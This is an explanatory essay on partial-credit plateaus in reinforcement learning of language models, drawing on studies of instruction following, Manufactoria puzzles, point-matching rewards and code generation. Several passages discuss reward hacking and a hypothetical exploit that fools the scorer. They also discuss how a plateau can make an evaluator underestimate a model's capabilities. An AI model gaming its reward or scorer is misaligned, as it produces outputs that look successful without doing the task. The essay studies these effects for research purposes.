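# Partial-credit plateaus: restraint worth keeping, or a false ceiling on what a model can do?

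## Instruction following: a model that learns only the easier requirement

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. Some rewards give partial credit, which a model earns for an output that meets only some of a task's requirements. Training can then settle on outputs that reliably earn partial credit, while full solutions, which meet every requirement, stay rare. A stretch of training in which the partial reward has levelled off in this way is a partial-credit plateau.

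Such a plateau could be useful restraint or a false ceiling. On the restraint reading, it is a case of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing its measure as high as possible, and it lowers the pressure towards risky or exploitative strategies. On the false-ceiling reading, it hides what the model could do with a different reward or more training.

A plateau of this kind can form on a task with only two formatting rules. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues at Princeton (2026) trained language models of one to three billion parameters to obey two rules in the same response, with half the reward for each. When a model already obeyed one rule much more often than the other, training could teach it the easy rule and leave the hard one unlearned. The group also worked out mathematically how this can happen. They describe "mediocre" outputs that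 attract probability and stall training. With partial credit, a mediocre output is one that meets some of the requirements, and the stall is the plateau.

### How a mediocre output draws probability

The mathematics treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Here the policy chooses among a finite list of outputs to a single prompt. Each output y has a score, its logit ℓ(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

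π(y) = exp ℓ(y) / Σ exp ℓ(z), with the sum running over all outputs z.

Training climbs the expected reward V = Σ π(z) r(z) in very small steps. Raise one logit ℓ(y) slightly, and π(y) goes up at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)), while every other probability π(z) goes down at the rate π(y)π(z). Multiply these changes by the rewards and add them up, and the slope of V with respect to ℓ(y) comes out as

π(y) · (r(y) − V).

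The bracketed term is the output's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyze, a logit is the inner product of the output's feature vector with the parameters being trained. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (each of length one and at right angles to the others), each logit can change without affecting the others. The slope is then also the rate at which an output's logit grows, which equals the output's probability times its advantage.

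The problem comes from the first factor, the output's probability. Suppose a full solution earns 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre output earns 0.8 and has probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.79 is spread over many outputs that each earn −1. The mean reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The full solution has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but its logit grows at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.0162. The mediocre output's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than seventeen times as fast.

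Since probabilities sum to one, an output gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. That average is about 0.057 in the example, nearly all of it due to the mediocre output. The full solution's 0.0162 falls short, so its probability at first sinks, even though it is the best output on the list. (The thin spread matters. If five or fewer outputs shared the 0.79 equally, their logits would drop fast enough for the full solution to gain from the start.)

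If the mediocre output instead receives a reward of −1 like the rest, the mean reward drops to −0.98, the mediocre output's advantage turns slightly negative, and only the full solution's logit grows.

The same rule explains why the policy stays at the mediocre output. Suppose the policy now gives that output a probability of 0.999 and the full solution 0.001. The mean reward is then 0.8002, the full solution's advantage has shrunk to just under 0.2, and its logit grows at about 0.0002. With only these two outputs left, the full solution would need about 2,500 units of time to take over, and ten times as long from a probability of 0.0001. The policy stalls even though the reward signal is not low at the start. In the worked example, the variance of the reward is about 0.54 when the mediocre output earns 0.8, and about 0.04 when it earns −1. Shang and colleagues point out that the case with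 the higher initial variance is the one that stalls, because the variance collapses once the policy has settled.

The derivation uses exact gradients, which account for every possible output, including those a real training run would never sample. A rare full solution still has little influence, so none of this depends on bad luck in sampling.

### Theorem 1 and the length of the delay

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had already described a "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, in which gradient ascent on any expectation under a softmax policy is necessarily sensitive to where it starts. According to Shang and colleagues, that work showed that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to move away from it, but did not show when training concentrates the policy there or how far.

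Their Theorem 1 addresses this gap. It assumes orthonormal features, one best output, one mediocre output whose reward is above the initial mean, and other outputs whose rewards are below it. It compares two training runs from the same initial policy, one maximizing the true reward and the other maximizing an altered version that gives the mediocre output the minimum reward. For any length of time T, if the best output's initial probability is small enough, the run on the true reward reaches near-maximal reward at least T later than the run on the altered one.

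The detailed version gives a bound for each run in terms of π, the initial probability of the full solution. With the mediocre reward in place, reaching near-maximal reward takes time at least of order π^(−14/13). When the mediocre output earns the minimum reward, it takes time at most of order π^(−1). The exponent −14/13 arises because the full solution's probability keeps falling until the policy almost always produces the mediocre output. By then, that probability is at most of order π^(14/13), a little below where it began, and the time to escape is inversely proportional to it.

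The ratio between these bounds grows only as π^(−1/13), so each tenfold cut in the full solution's initial probability widens the guaranteed ratio by about a fifth. The gap in time grows without limit, but the exponent 14/13 gives only a lower bound on the delay and little indication of its usual size. The theorem also applies only under narrow conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the full solution must have an initial probability below about one in a million, and low-scoring outputs must have between 4 and 8 per cent of the total, which leaves more than 90 per cent on the mediocre output before training begins. The worked example above, with 20 per cent, therefore illustrates the growth rule but lies outside the theorem.

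Shang and colleagues simulated some of the cases in between. They gave a five-output policy an initial probability of 0.5 on the mediocre output and 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 on the full solution, with the same three reward levels. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated. It stagnated for longer when the full solution started out less likely. When they set the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the full solution. The pattern held when they replaced exact gradients with gradients estimated from samples.

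### Reward errors that help and reward errors that harm

Shang and colleagues present all this as a theory of reward errors. An error is any difference between the ground truth reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward that training maximizes. In the theorem, the ground truth gives the mediocre output 0.8, and a proxy that wrongly gives it the minimum speeds up training. They call this a beneficial error, in contrast to the usual view that every error is harmful.

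Harmful reward errors come in two forms. If a bad output earns more proxy reward than the best one, maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. If a bad output earns a middling proxy reward and the policy is more likely to produce it than the best one, maximizing the proxy can still lead to the best output, but the policy may stall before it gets there. Partial credit can be an error of the second kind. When the designer wants only full solutions, the ground-truth reward is binary (1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else), so giving half a point for meeting half the requirements departs from it.

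Other reward errors are benign. A wrong reward below the policy's initial mean reward generally doesn't make the rewarded output more probable, and a wrong reward for a very improbable output barely affects training. The first case is relevant to partial credit, which tends to hold a policy in place only while it exceeds the policy's current average reward.

To test the categories outside the toy setting, the group trained four language models against 13 learned reward models. They then adjusted the standard accuracy score for reward models to ignore benign errors. The adjusted score was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve the language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the theory leaves most of the variation unexplained.

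### When the two outputs share features

Assuming orthonormal features simplifies the analysis, but in a neural network, an update that makes one response more likely changes the odds of many others. The theory represents this effect with the inner product of the feature vectors of the full solution and the mediocre output. The full solution's logit grows at its own rate plus the mediocre output's rate times that inner product. In the worked example, with unit-length vectors and an inner product of −0.1, the sum is 0.0162 − 0.0284, so the full solution's logit declines. With an inner product of +0.1, it grows at 0.0446, almost three times its own rate.

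Shang and colleagues prove a separate result for each case, with π again the initial probability of the full solution:

| Inner product of the two feature vectors | Time to near-maximal reward if the mediocre output keeps its reward | Time if the mediocre output earns the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (orthonormal features) | At least of order π^(−14/13) | At most of order π^(−1) |
| Negative (opposed features) | At least of order π^(−14/13 − α), with α between 0 and 1/13; never, for some initial policies | At most of order π^(−1) |
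| Positive, under further conditions on the lengths of the vectors | At most of order π^(−1) | Never, if the similarity is high enough |

With opposed features, certain initial policies never reach the mediocre output's reward in expectation, however long training runs, even though some parameters would put nearly all the probability on the full solution. The push against the full solution is so strong that the policy never clearly favours it over even the low-scoring output. The construction needs a specially chosen starting point, so it proves that a permanent stall is possible but doesn't establish how common one is.

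The advice is reversed in the bottom row. When a partial solution closely resembles a full one, pushing the policy away from the partial solution also pushes it away from the full one, so withholding partial credit can permanently prevent the policy from reaching the full solution. Intuitively, a program that needs one more line leads toward the full solution, while a trick that earns half the points in a way incompatible with the real task keeps the policy from reaching it. This interpretation goes beyond the theorems, which are about vectors. The experiments on language models measure how often the outputs meet each requirement, not whether the underlying features align.

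Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory simplifies training by assuming a policy whose logits are linear in its parameters, exact gradients, and a single prompt. None of these assumptions holds for a language model in training, which is why the experiment matters.

### Two constraints, two rewards

The requirements came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts from a public dataset and added the same pair of requirements to each. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, one pair asked for a response that starts with a verb and whose words each begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Only the first requirement is easy to meet by accident. Another pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and for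 every word to be on a new line.

They trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each output against other outputs sampled for the same prompt. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 outputs per prompt, and they used no penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. One set of runs gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a binary reward of 1 for satisfying both constraints and 0 otherwise.

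With the lopsided pair, partial credit trained the model to satisfy only the easier constraint, whereas binary reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work when the model initially met the two constraints about equally often. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. For Llama, the lopsided pair required at least five pronouns, and each sentence had to begin with the last word of the previous one. For OLMo, the harder constraint was that every sentence had to be exactly five words longer than the one before.

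With binary reward, the policy in the lopsided Qwen setting learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on whether enough full solutions appeared early, and runs diverged even with the same random seed because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. A designer with that pair of constraints therefore had to choose between a reward that taught one of them and a reward with about even odds of teaching both or neither.

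Shang and colleagues also report two exceptions to the rule about starting probabilities. In both, Qwen3-1.7B initially met one constraint much more often than the other but learned both quickly under partial credit. One pair combined every standard punctuation mark with at least seven names from a list. The other combined an opening verb with counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. Binary reward also taught both constraints in one pair but failed in the other. They note that binary reward often fails when the model almost never meets both constraints at first. An opening verb appears both in the pair that stalled under partial credit and in one that did not, so the easy requirement alone does not determine the outcome. Perhaps progress on one constraint sometimes carries over to the other, as the theory of similar features would allow, but the experiment does not test this.

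The group tried several pairs for each model and reported those whose behaviour they judged representative. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a mechanism, but it leaves the frequency of these patterns unknown.

A "full solution" may not be a good answer, because IFBench rewards a response for satisfying constraints, whatever it says. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) separates constraint satisfaction from response quality, which requires a substantive answer to the request, and argues that following instructions takes both. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived. A response whose words start with successive letters of the alphabet may earn the full reward and still be useless to the person who asked. On this task, the policy stuck on the opening verb could well be giving the better answers, but the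 probabilities that Shang and colleagues plot don't show whether it is.

### Ordinary maximization and what it leaves alone

The policy in the theorem stays near the mediocre output for a long time because the slope there is almost flat. This differs from satisficing, in which the search stops once an option clears a threshold. The policy has no threshold, and each training step raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. With orthonormal features, the plateau is only a delay, and some pressure toward the full solution remains throughout, however weak. With opposed features, the plateau can become permanent, but because of the geometry and the starting point rather than any preference for modest results.

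This weakens the view of a plateau as mild optimization, but part of that view survives. If we replace the full solution in the worked example with an exploit that fools the scorer, earns 1, and starts at probability 0.01, every number stays the same. The exploit's probability falls at first, and the policy settles on honest partial work. A plateau can therefore hold back rare exploits while it lasts. Shang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their growth rule. However, the rule does not distinguish honest outputs from exploits. If the exploit is the common output and earns the 0.8, the policy concentrates on it, and the probability of the rare honest solution falls. The protection therefore depends on which behaviour was likelier before training, and it carries no guaranteed limit on harm.

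The lopsided pair gives firmer support to the false-ceiling view. Qwen3-1.7B learned to combine the two rules in about half of the binary runs, though the partial-credit runs on the same prompts might suggest that it couldn't. The partial-credit score therefore understated what the model could learn through reinforcement learning. A single binary run would also have been a poor test of capability, since the model had about an even chance of learning nothing.

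Training ended too soon to tell whether the stalled runs were permanently stuck or would have recovered by themselves. Shang and colleagues planned a learning-rate schedule for eight passes over the data but stopped after four, at 1,000 steps, because success rates had tended to level off by then. For models that almost never produce a full solution at the start, they suggest studying rewards that change during training, with partial credit first and binary reward later. By the growth rule, switching to binary reward stops reinforcing the mediocre output, whether the full-reward alternative is an honest solution or an exploit.

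## Manufactoria: a plateau that ended when the reward changed

Shang and colleagues suggest studying partial credit followed by binary reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already tried this order in *RL Grokking Recipe*, where they trained a small language model on programming puzzles it had failed on every attempt. Under partial credit alone, training plateaued. After the switch to binary reward, the model kept failing for hundreds of steps, then quite suddenly learned to solve nearly all the puzzles.

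### The puzzles

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a row of coloured marks, and the factory must accept or reject the robot according to those colours. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text-based programming language and invented new puzzles for it, so that neither the syntax nor the answers could have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

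A program in this language is a set of linked nodes. A puller removes the mark at the front of the tape and sends the robot to another node depending on the mark's colour. One type of puller handles red and blue, another handles yellow and green, and both have a spare branch for an empty tape or a colour outside their pair. A painter adds a mark to the end of the tape. The robot is accepted if it reaches the END node and rejected if it reaches the NONE node or loops forever.

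The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS. Each requires a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red), at any position. The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Training started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters that solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

Sun and colleagues print one of the model's failures, on the BRRR puzzle. The response correctly proposes a finite-state machine, a program that tracks how much of the pattern it has matched so far. But the program rejects a tape at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR. It rejects BBRRR, although the response claims that it accepts that tape. The program still correctly rejects every tape that lacks the pattern, so it could earn substantial partial credit, depending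 on the mix of test tapes.

After training, the model's program for the same puzzle keeps searching after a mismatch, where the old one stopped. If it reads a blue mark when it expects a red one, it treats the blue as the possible start of a new match. A yellow or green mark sends the program back to its beginning. Without these fallback links, the program would check only the start of the tape instead of searching all of it.

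### Three training runs

All three runs used GRPO. Each step took 48 puzzles and sampled 16 programs for each, 768 programs in all.

Training stagnated when the reward was binary from the start. When all 16 programs for a puzzle earn zero, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Pass-rate reward, which gives each program partial credit equal to the fraction of tests it passes, got training started because some failed programs pass more tests than others. The reward rose, then levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test. This is a partial-credit plateau in the strict sense. At 768 programs a step, the policy produced less than one full solution every 13 steps.

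In the staged run, Sun and colleagues used pass-rate reward only as a warm-up and then switched to binary reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and at the end of training the model solved the whole test set. They call the jump "grokking", a term earlier work used for networks that memorize a small training set and then, much later, abruptly begin to generalize.

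In their account, the switch helps because the warm-up moves the policy into a region where full solutions come within reach, and binary reward then reinforces them. The growth rule of Shang and colleagues suggests that the switch also helps because binary reward no longer reinforces the flawed programs, which fill nearly every group of 16 on the plateau, so the rare successes don't have to compete with them. Even if the success rate had stayed at one in 10,000, 450 steps would have produced about 35 groups containing a full solution.

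However, most of the flat stretch in the staged run came after the reward changed, when the model could no longer earn partial credit. The change explains the jump only if pass-rate training would have stayed flat for just as long. The wait also used a lot of compute. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 graphics processors, so the 450 flat steps took about 32 hours.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen earlier. Keeping successful responses and mixing up to three of them into later batches for the same puzzle did this, but the policy then converged more slowly. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also brought the jump forward, but made training somewhat less stable. Sometimes the model repeated its original mistake after seeing the feedback.

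They also got the model to master HAS without the warm-up, by training it on three basic families, then on REGEX, in which the tape has to match a pattern of repeated colours, and finally on HAS. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty that treats the tape as a binary number, the model never got beyond a low pass rate on HAS. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in a tape, and this shared structure seems to have mattered more than the difficulty.

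### Replications and failures

Three further runs showed the same long flat stretch, jump and convergence: Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX, the 14-billion-parameter model Nemotron-14B on HAS, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on BouncingSim. BouncingSim is a set of more conventional tasks in which the model writes Python code to predict where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be. The REGEX run collapsed when training continued past convergence.

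The BouncingSim run used binary reward throughout, because the initial policy could already solve some of the basic tasks. Success on the training tasks still stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70 per cent at around step 200. A long plateau followed by a jump can therefore occur without partial credit, so a flat curve doesn't by itself show that partial credit is holding a policy back.

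The recipe failed on another Manufactoria family, PREPEND, which asks for a program that puts colours such as BR at the front of the tape. Painters can only add marks to the end, so one solution is to mark where the original tape stops, paint the new colours after the mark, and then move each old colour from the front to the back. The pass rate rose modestly and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. The HAS and PREPEND plateaus would have looked much alike in the early steps from the reward curve alone. A two-stage schedule of this kind also brought no gain on ordinary code-generation problems.

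Sun and colleagues used BouncingSim to test how far a learned skill carries over. After training on basic scenes, the model solved 70 to 85 per cent of new basic scenes, 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder ones, and under 10 per cent of hard ones. Its success on unseen combinations of familiar features, such as a box that both rotates and moves, rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent, which they attribute to the way code modules fit together. Success stayed near zero on scenes that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with special starting conditions that make the ball's path periodic.

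### Did training create the ability or uncover it?

Sun and colleagues take the HAS result as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the initial policy could not carry out. They add that it can also only sharpen existing skills, and that the outcome depends on the reward, the data and the task's difficulty.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods achieve only sharpening. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using rewards that a program can check. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the initial models overtook them. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter initial model solved about 9 per cent more problems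 than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts each. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the initial model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 out of 25. They also found, though they checked only two problems, that the trained model's responses were among those the initial model was most likely to produce. More recently, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported a similar result, in which reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

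If sharpening is the whole story, the initial policy could already write working HAS programs, and training only made them common. The failure in 128 attempts is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Suppose the initial policy wrote 128 programs for each of the 100 test puzzles and every one failed. If the puzzles were equally hard, those 12,800 failures would still be just about compatible with a success rate of one in 4,000. The failed binary run is better evidence, since every hundred steps added 76,800 attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain the answer given an astronomical number of samples, so a claim that working programs were "already present" needs to specify a success rate. They limit their own claim to budgets of 128 or 1,024 attempts.

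Other work has tested models with that many attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a model that learned an artificial grammar, with pretraining under the experimenters' control. On the hardest problems, the model scored zero before reinforcement learning, even with 1,024 attempts, and could solve them within 16 afterwards. The paper argues that the initial model already had the single steps and a few weakly supported chains of steps, and that training assembled them into complete procedures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning produced a new combination of skills only when the model had a sufficient grasp of each one. When earlier supervised training had already covered the combined task, the model from before reinforcement learning caught up with the one from after it at 32 attempts, so reinforcement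 learning had only amplified an existing ability.

*KARL* (2026) also reports that training gave new abilities to agents built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts beat the best of 16 from the initial model. This is weaker evidence, because in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the initial models often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

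Part of the disagreement is about what produces new capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can create them, but attributes this to the whole system of rewards, search, interaction and new information. Together, it argues, these get the model past a barrier that reweighting its existing outputs would not cross. On HAS, the per-test scores could plausibly be the new information, since binary reward gave no signal to a policy that never succeeded.

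*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) replaces the question with a count of the groups of attempts that training can expect to contain a success with the new behaviour. In the paper's artificial environment, reinforcement learning discovered the behaviour when this count was above a threshold and only sharpened the existing policy when it was below. This would fit HAS well, since the warm-up could have raised the count above the threshold. But the paper covers only one kind of behaviour, switching after one's own failures, and one family of algorithms. Its fitted formula also did not predict results for training settings outside the range it was fitted to.

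The printed HAS programs best fit the idea of assembly. Before training, the model could already describe a finite-state machine and link its states, but it lacked a reliable way to recover from a mismatch in an unfamiliar language. Two responses to one puzzle can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the strategy was neither wholly new nor fully present before training.

### What an evaluator on the plateau would have reported

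An evaluator who examined the model at the end of the pass-rate run would naturally report that it can write programs that pass some of the tests but cannot solve HAS. By then the partial score had been flat for some time, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. If the puzzles were equally hard, drawing 128 programs for each would solve at most about 1 per cent of them.

This is correct about sampling but badly wrong about what the model could do after a little more training. With the same 742 training puzzles, the same network needed only a different reward and about a day and a half of computing to solve the entire family. An evaluator who switched rewards but stopped after 400 steps would have written nearly the same report as one who never switched.

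How the evaluator could have avoided the mistake depends on whether training created the ability or uncovered it. More samples or a better prompt might reveal a skill that exists but rarely appears. If training has to assemble the skill, only further training will show it, and tests for hidden ability have to account for that. In both cases, the plateau was too low an estimate of what the model could do for anyone able to fine-tune it. But the same recipe produced no improvement beyond the plateau on PREPEND, so it would also be a mistake to assume that every plateau is a false ceiling.

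Little evidence from HAS supports the view that the plateau was useful restraint. The flawed programs were wrong without being any safer, and the plateau ended when the experimenters changed one setting.

### Partial credit that leaves the optimum alone

Reward designers have long wanted partial credit that speeds up learning without changing what the best policy is. The classic method is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. It gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how close the state seems to be to success. Each step from s to s′ then earns

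r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel in pairs when one sums them over an attempt, leaving only Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the sum is the same for every attempt at a given problem. No attempt can overtake another, and the best policies stay the best.

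The drawback is that a failed attempt keeps none of its partial credit. An attempt that climbs to a potential of 0.6 and stops there gains 0.6 along the way and loses 0.6 at the end. The early gains can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps. But Sun and colleagues used GRPO with one score per program, so shaping would add the same constant to all 16 scores, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's average. Potential-based shaping in its strict form would therefore not have changed the failed binary run on HAS.

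Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, let failed attempts keep their credit. Their method starts from one reference solution per problem and breaks it into n "reasoning points", such as intermediate results, with the final answer as the last. A measure φ(s) counts how many of these points an attempt has reached so far. The attempt is cut into segments, and each segment earns the increase it brings:

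r̂ = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it).

A segment that derives two new intermediate results earns 2, and one that only repeats earlier reasoning earns 0. For open-ended mathematics, a separate language model judges which results the text has reached.

With this way of counting, an attempt that follows the reference solution almost to the end and then fails might outscore one that finds the answer by a shorter route. Fu and colleagues prevent this with "shortcutting". They draw a graph of which points depend on which, and also count a point as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Since every point leads to the final answer, a correct answer earns all n points by any route.

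Their Proposition 4.1 states that if some policy reaches the answer with probability one, then progressive point matching and binary reward have the same optimal policies. The proof starts from the fact that the segment rewards add up to φ at the end of the attempt. φ can't exceed n, and shortcutting ensures that it equals n exactly when the attempt succeeds. So a policy maximizes expected reward only if it always succeeds, and the same is true under binary reward.

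The assumption matters. Suppose a problem is worth ten points and only two policies are available. One solves the problem 30 per cent of the time and otherwise earns a single point, for an average of 3.7. The other always earns six. Binary reward favours the first policy, while point matching favours the second, which never solves the problem. When no policy can succeed reliably, the optimum under point matching can be a partial solution, and training could plateau there even if it worked as intended. Fu and colleagues recognize one such case, in which the limit on response length is too short for a complete solution and the best a policy can do is maximize partial progress.

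Even where the assumption holds, the proposition doesn't cover how training reaches the optimum. Pass-rate training on HAS stalled even though its reward has the right optimum. That reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when a program passes every test, and the staged run ended with a policy that wrote such programs almost every time.

### What point matching achieved

The main advantage of progressive point matching is that it ties credit to the part of the response that earned it. Fu and colleagues analyze the signal-to-noise ratio of the training gradient, which is its average size divided by its spread across samples. Suppose a problem has n points, and an attempt reaches each with probability p once it has reached the earlier ones that point depends on. Under binary reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so if p is one half, going from 10 points to 20 cuts it by a factor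 of 32. If each response gets a single partial-credit score, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n under certain regularity conditions, which is a factor of 1.4 in the same example. Scoring each segment separately gives a better ratio than either, and when the points are independent, the ratio improves as n grows.

They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, which generates artificial word problems of adjustable length. Each method used the same number of training tokens. The success rates were:

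| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Binary reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, one score per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On short problems partial credit made little difference, and a rival method that rewards the likelihood of the reference solution did better than all of these, with 82.8 per cent. On long problems, scoring by segment did clearly better. But these runs combined the point-matching reward with the binary reward. When Fu and colleagues removed the binary reward on the longest problems, success dropped from 19.1 to 6.3 per cent, hardly better than no training. They found that the binary reward helps the model learn to format its answers and finish within the length limit. As on HAS, partial credit worked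 when a reward for full solutions accompanied or followed it, and did very little alone.

Results on real mathematics were more mixed. After training on hard competition-style problems, Qwen3-4B solved 25.8 per cent of them in one attempt, compared with 20.3 per cent when trained with binary reward. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 53.5 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent with binary reward.

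The proof may also not hold in practice, because the language model that draws the dependency graphs is instructed not to let a final answer make specific derivations or case analyses redundant. If it follows this instruction exactly, a correct answer reached by another route can receive less than full credit. Another limitation is that the reference solutions for these mathematics problems came from Gemini, a stronger model, so the reward contained information that the trained model did not have to discover.

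The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems, chosen because the initial model had failed each one 16 times in a row. Binary reward achieved nothing on them. Progressive point matching raised pass@1 from 0.4 to 3.5 per cent and pass@8 from 2.3 to 14.8 per cent, more than twice the pass@8 of the best competing method. Most of the problems remained unsolved, but ordinary training gets no signal from them at all.

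Developers have good reason to want such methods, since a plateau wastes computing, and Fu and colleagues present theirs as a small modification to a standard algorithm. Any restraint that comes from a plateau therefore lasts only until someone tries another reward or schedule and finds one that works. Overcoming the plateau may not even require further training. On the 382 hard problems, the policy with the best pass@8 had trained with responses of at most about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that length it solved 0.5 per cent of the problems in one attempt, and nearly all its reward came from partial progress. When Fu and colleagues let the same policy write four times as much, its success rate rose sevenfold.

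## Code generation: the same ceiling with and without partial credit

On Manufactoria, the model got past its plateau some time after the experimenters replaced pass-rate reward with binary reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two rewards on ordinary programming problems. The models reached almost the same level with either reward alone or with one after the other. Since they levelled off at about the same height without partial credit, partial credit probably did not cause the plateau on these problems.

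### Three models and two algorithms

The problems came from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects recent contest problems. Li and colleagues trained on 3,521 older problems and tested on 403 newer ones. They used three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the last does not reason at length before it answers. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. Only the reward differed between the runs they compared.

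Most runs used GRPO, which in its standard form divides each program's advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. For the DeepSeek model they also tried RLOO (short for "reinforce leave-one-out"), which compares each program with the average of the other 15 and leaves out the division. The results on the test problems were:

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
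|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first row, pass-rate reward leads by 0.3 points, or about one test problem. The only sizeable gap at one attempt is with Qwen3-4B, where binary reward leads. At 16 attempts, binary reward leads in every comparison, by seven to nine problems.

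The two GRPO runs of the DeepSeek model also solved nearly the same training problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. Both runs solved 2,650 problems and failed 774, so they agreed on 97 per cent. Only the binary-reward run solved another 52, and only the pass-rate run solved another 45. These small, similar counts are evidence against partial credit having hidden an ability, because the binary run should then have solved many problems that the pass-rate run could not.

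About 40 per cent of attempts succeeded, so this is not a partial-credit plateau in the strict sense. The 774 problems that neither run solved come closest to one.

Early in training with GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster with pass-rate reward than with binary reward, but the binary run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division explains the difference, since it can enlarge the advantages of partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

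They also tried the order that had worked on Manufactoria, with 256 steps of pass-rate reward followed by 512 of binary reward. This run reached 40.6 per cent for pass@1 and 57.8 per cent for pass@16, level with the run that used binary reward throughout. Its pass@16 was 2.2 points higher than with pass-rate reward throughout, a difference of about nine problems out of 403. Partial credit may therefore have kept the model from solving a few problems at larger numbers of attempts, until binary reward restored that ability. That would be a small hidden ceiling of a kind, though some of the difference could be chance.

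A third variant gave harder tests more weight and did no better, with 40.4 and 55.3 per cent. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports a similar result from using partial credit to train a separate reward model that judges programs. Training against it gave an average score of 42.4 when the reward model had learned from pass ratios and 42.9 when it had learned from binary outcomes.

### Why a denser signal did not help

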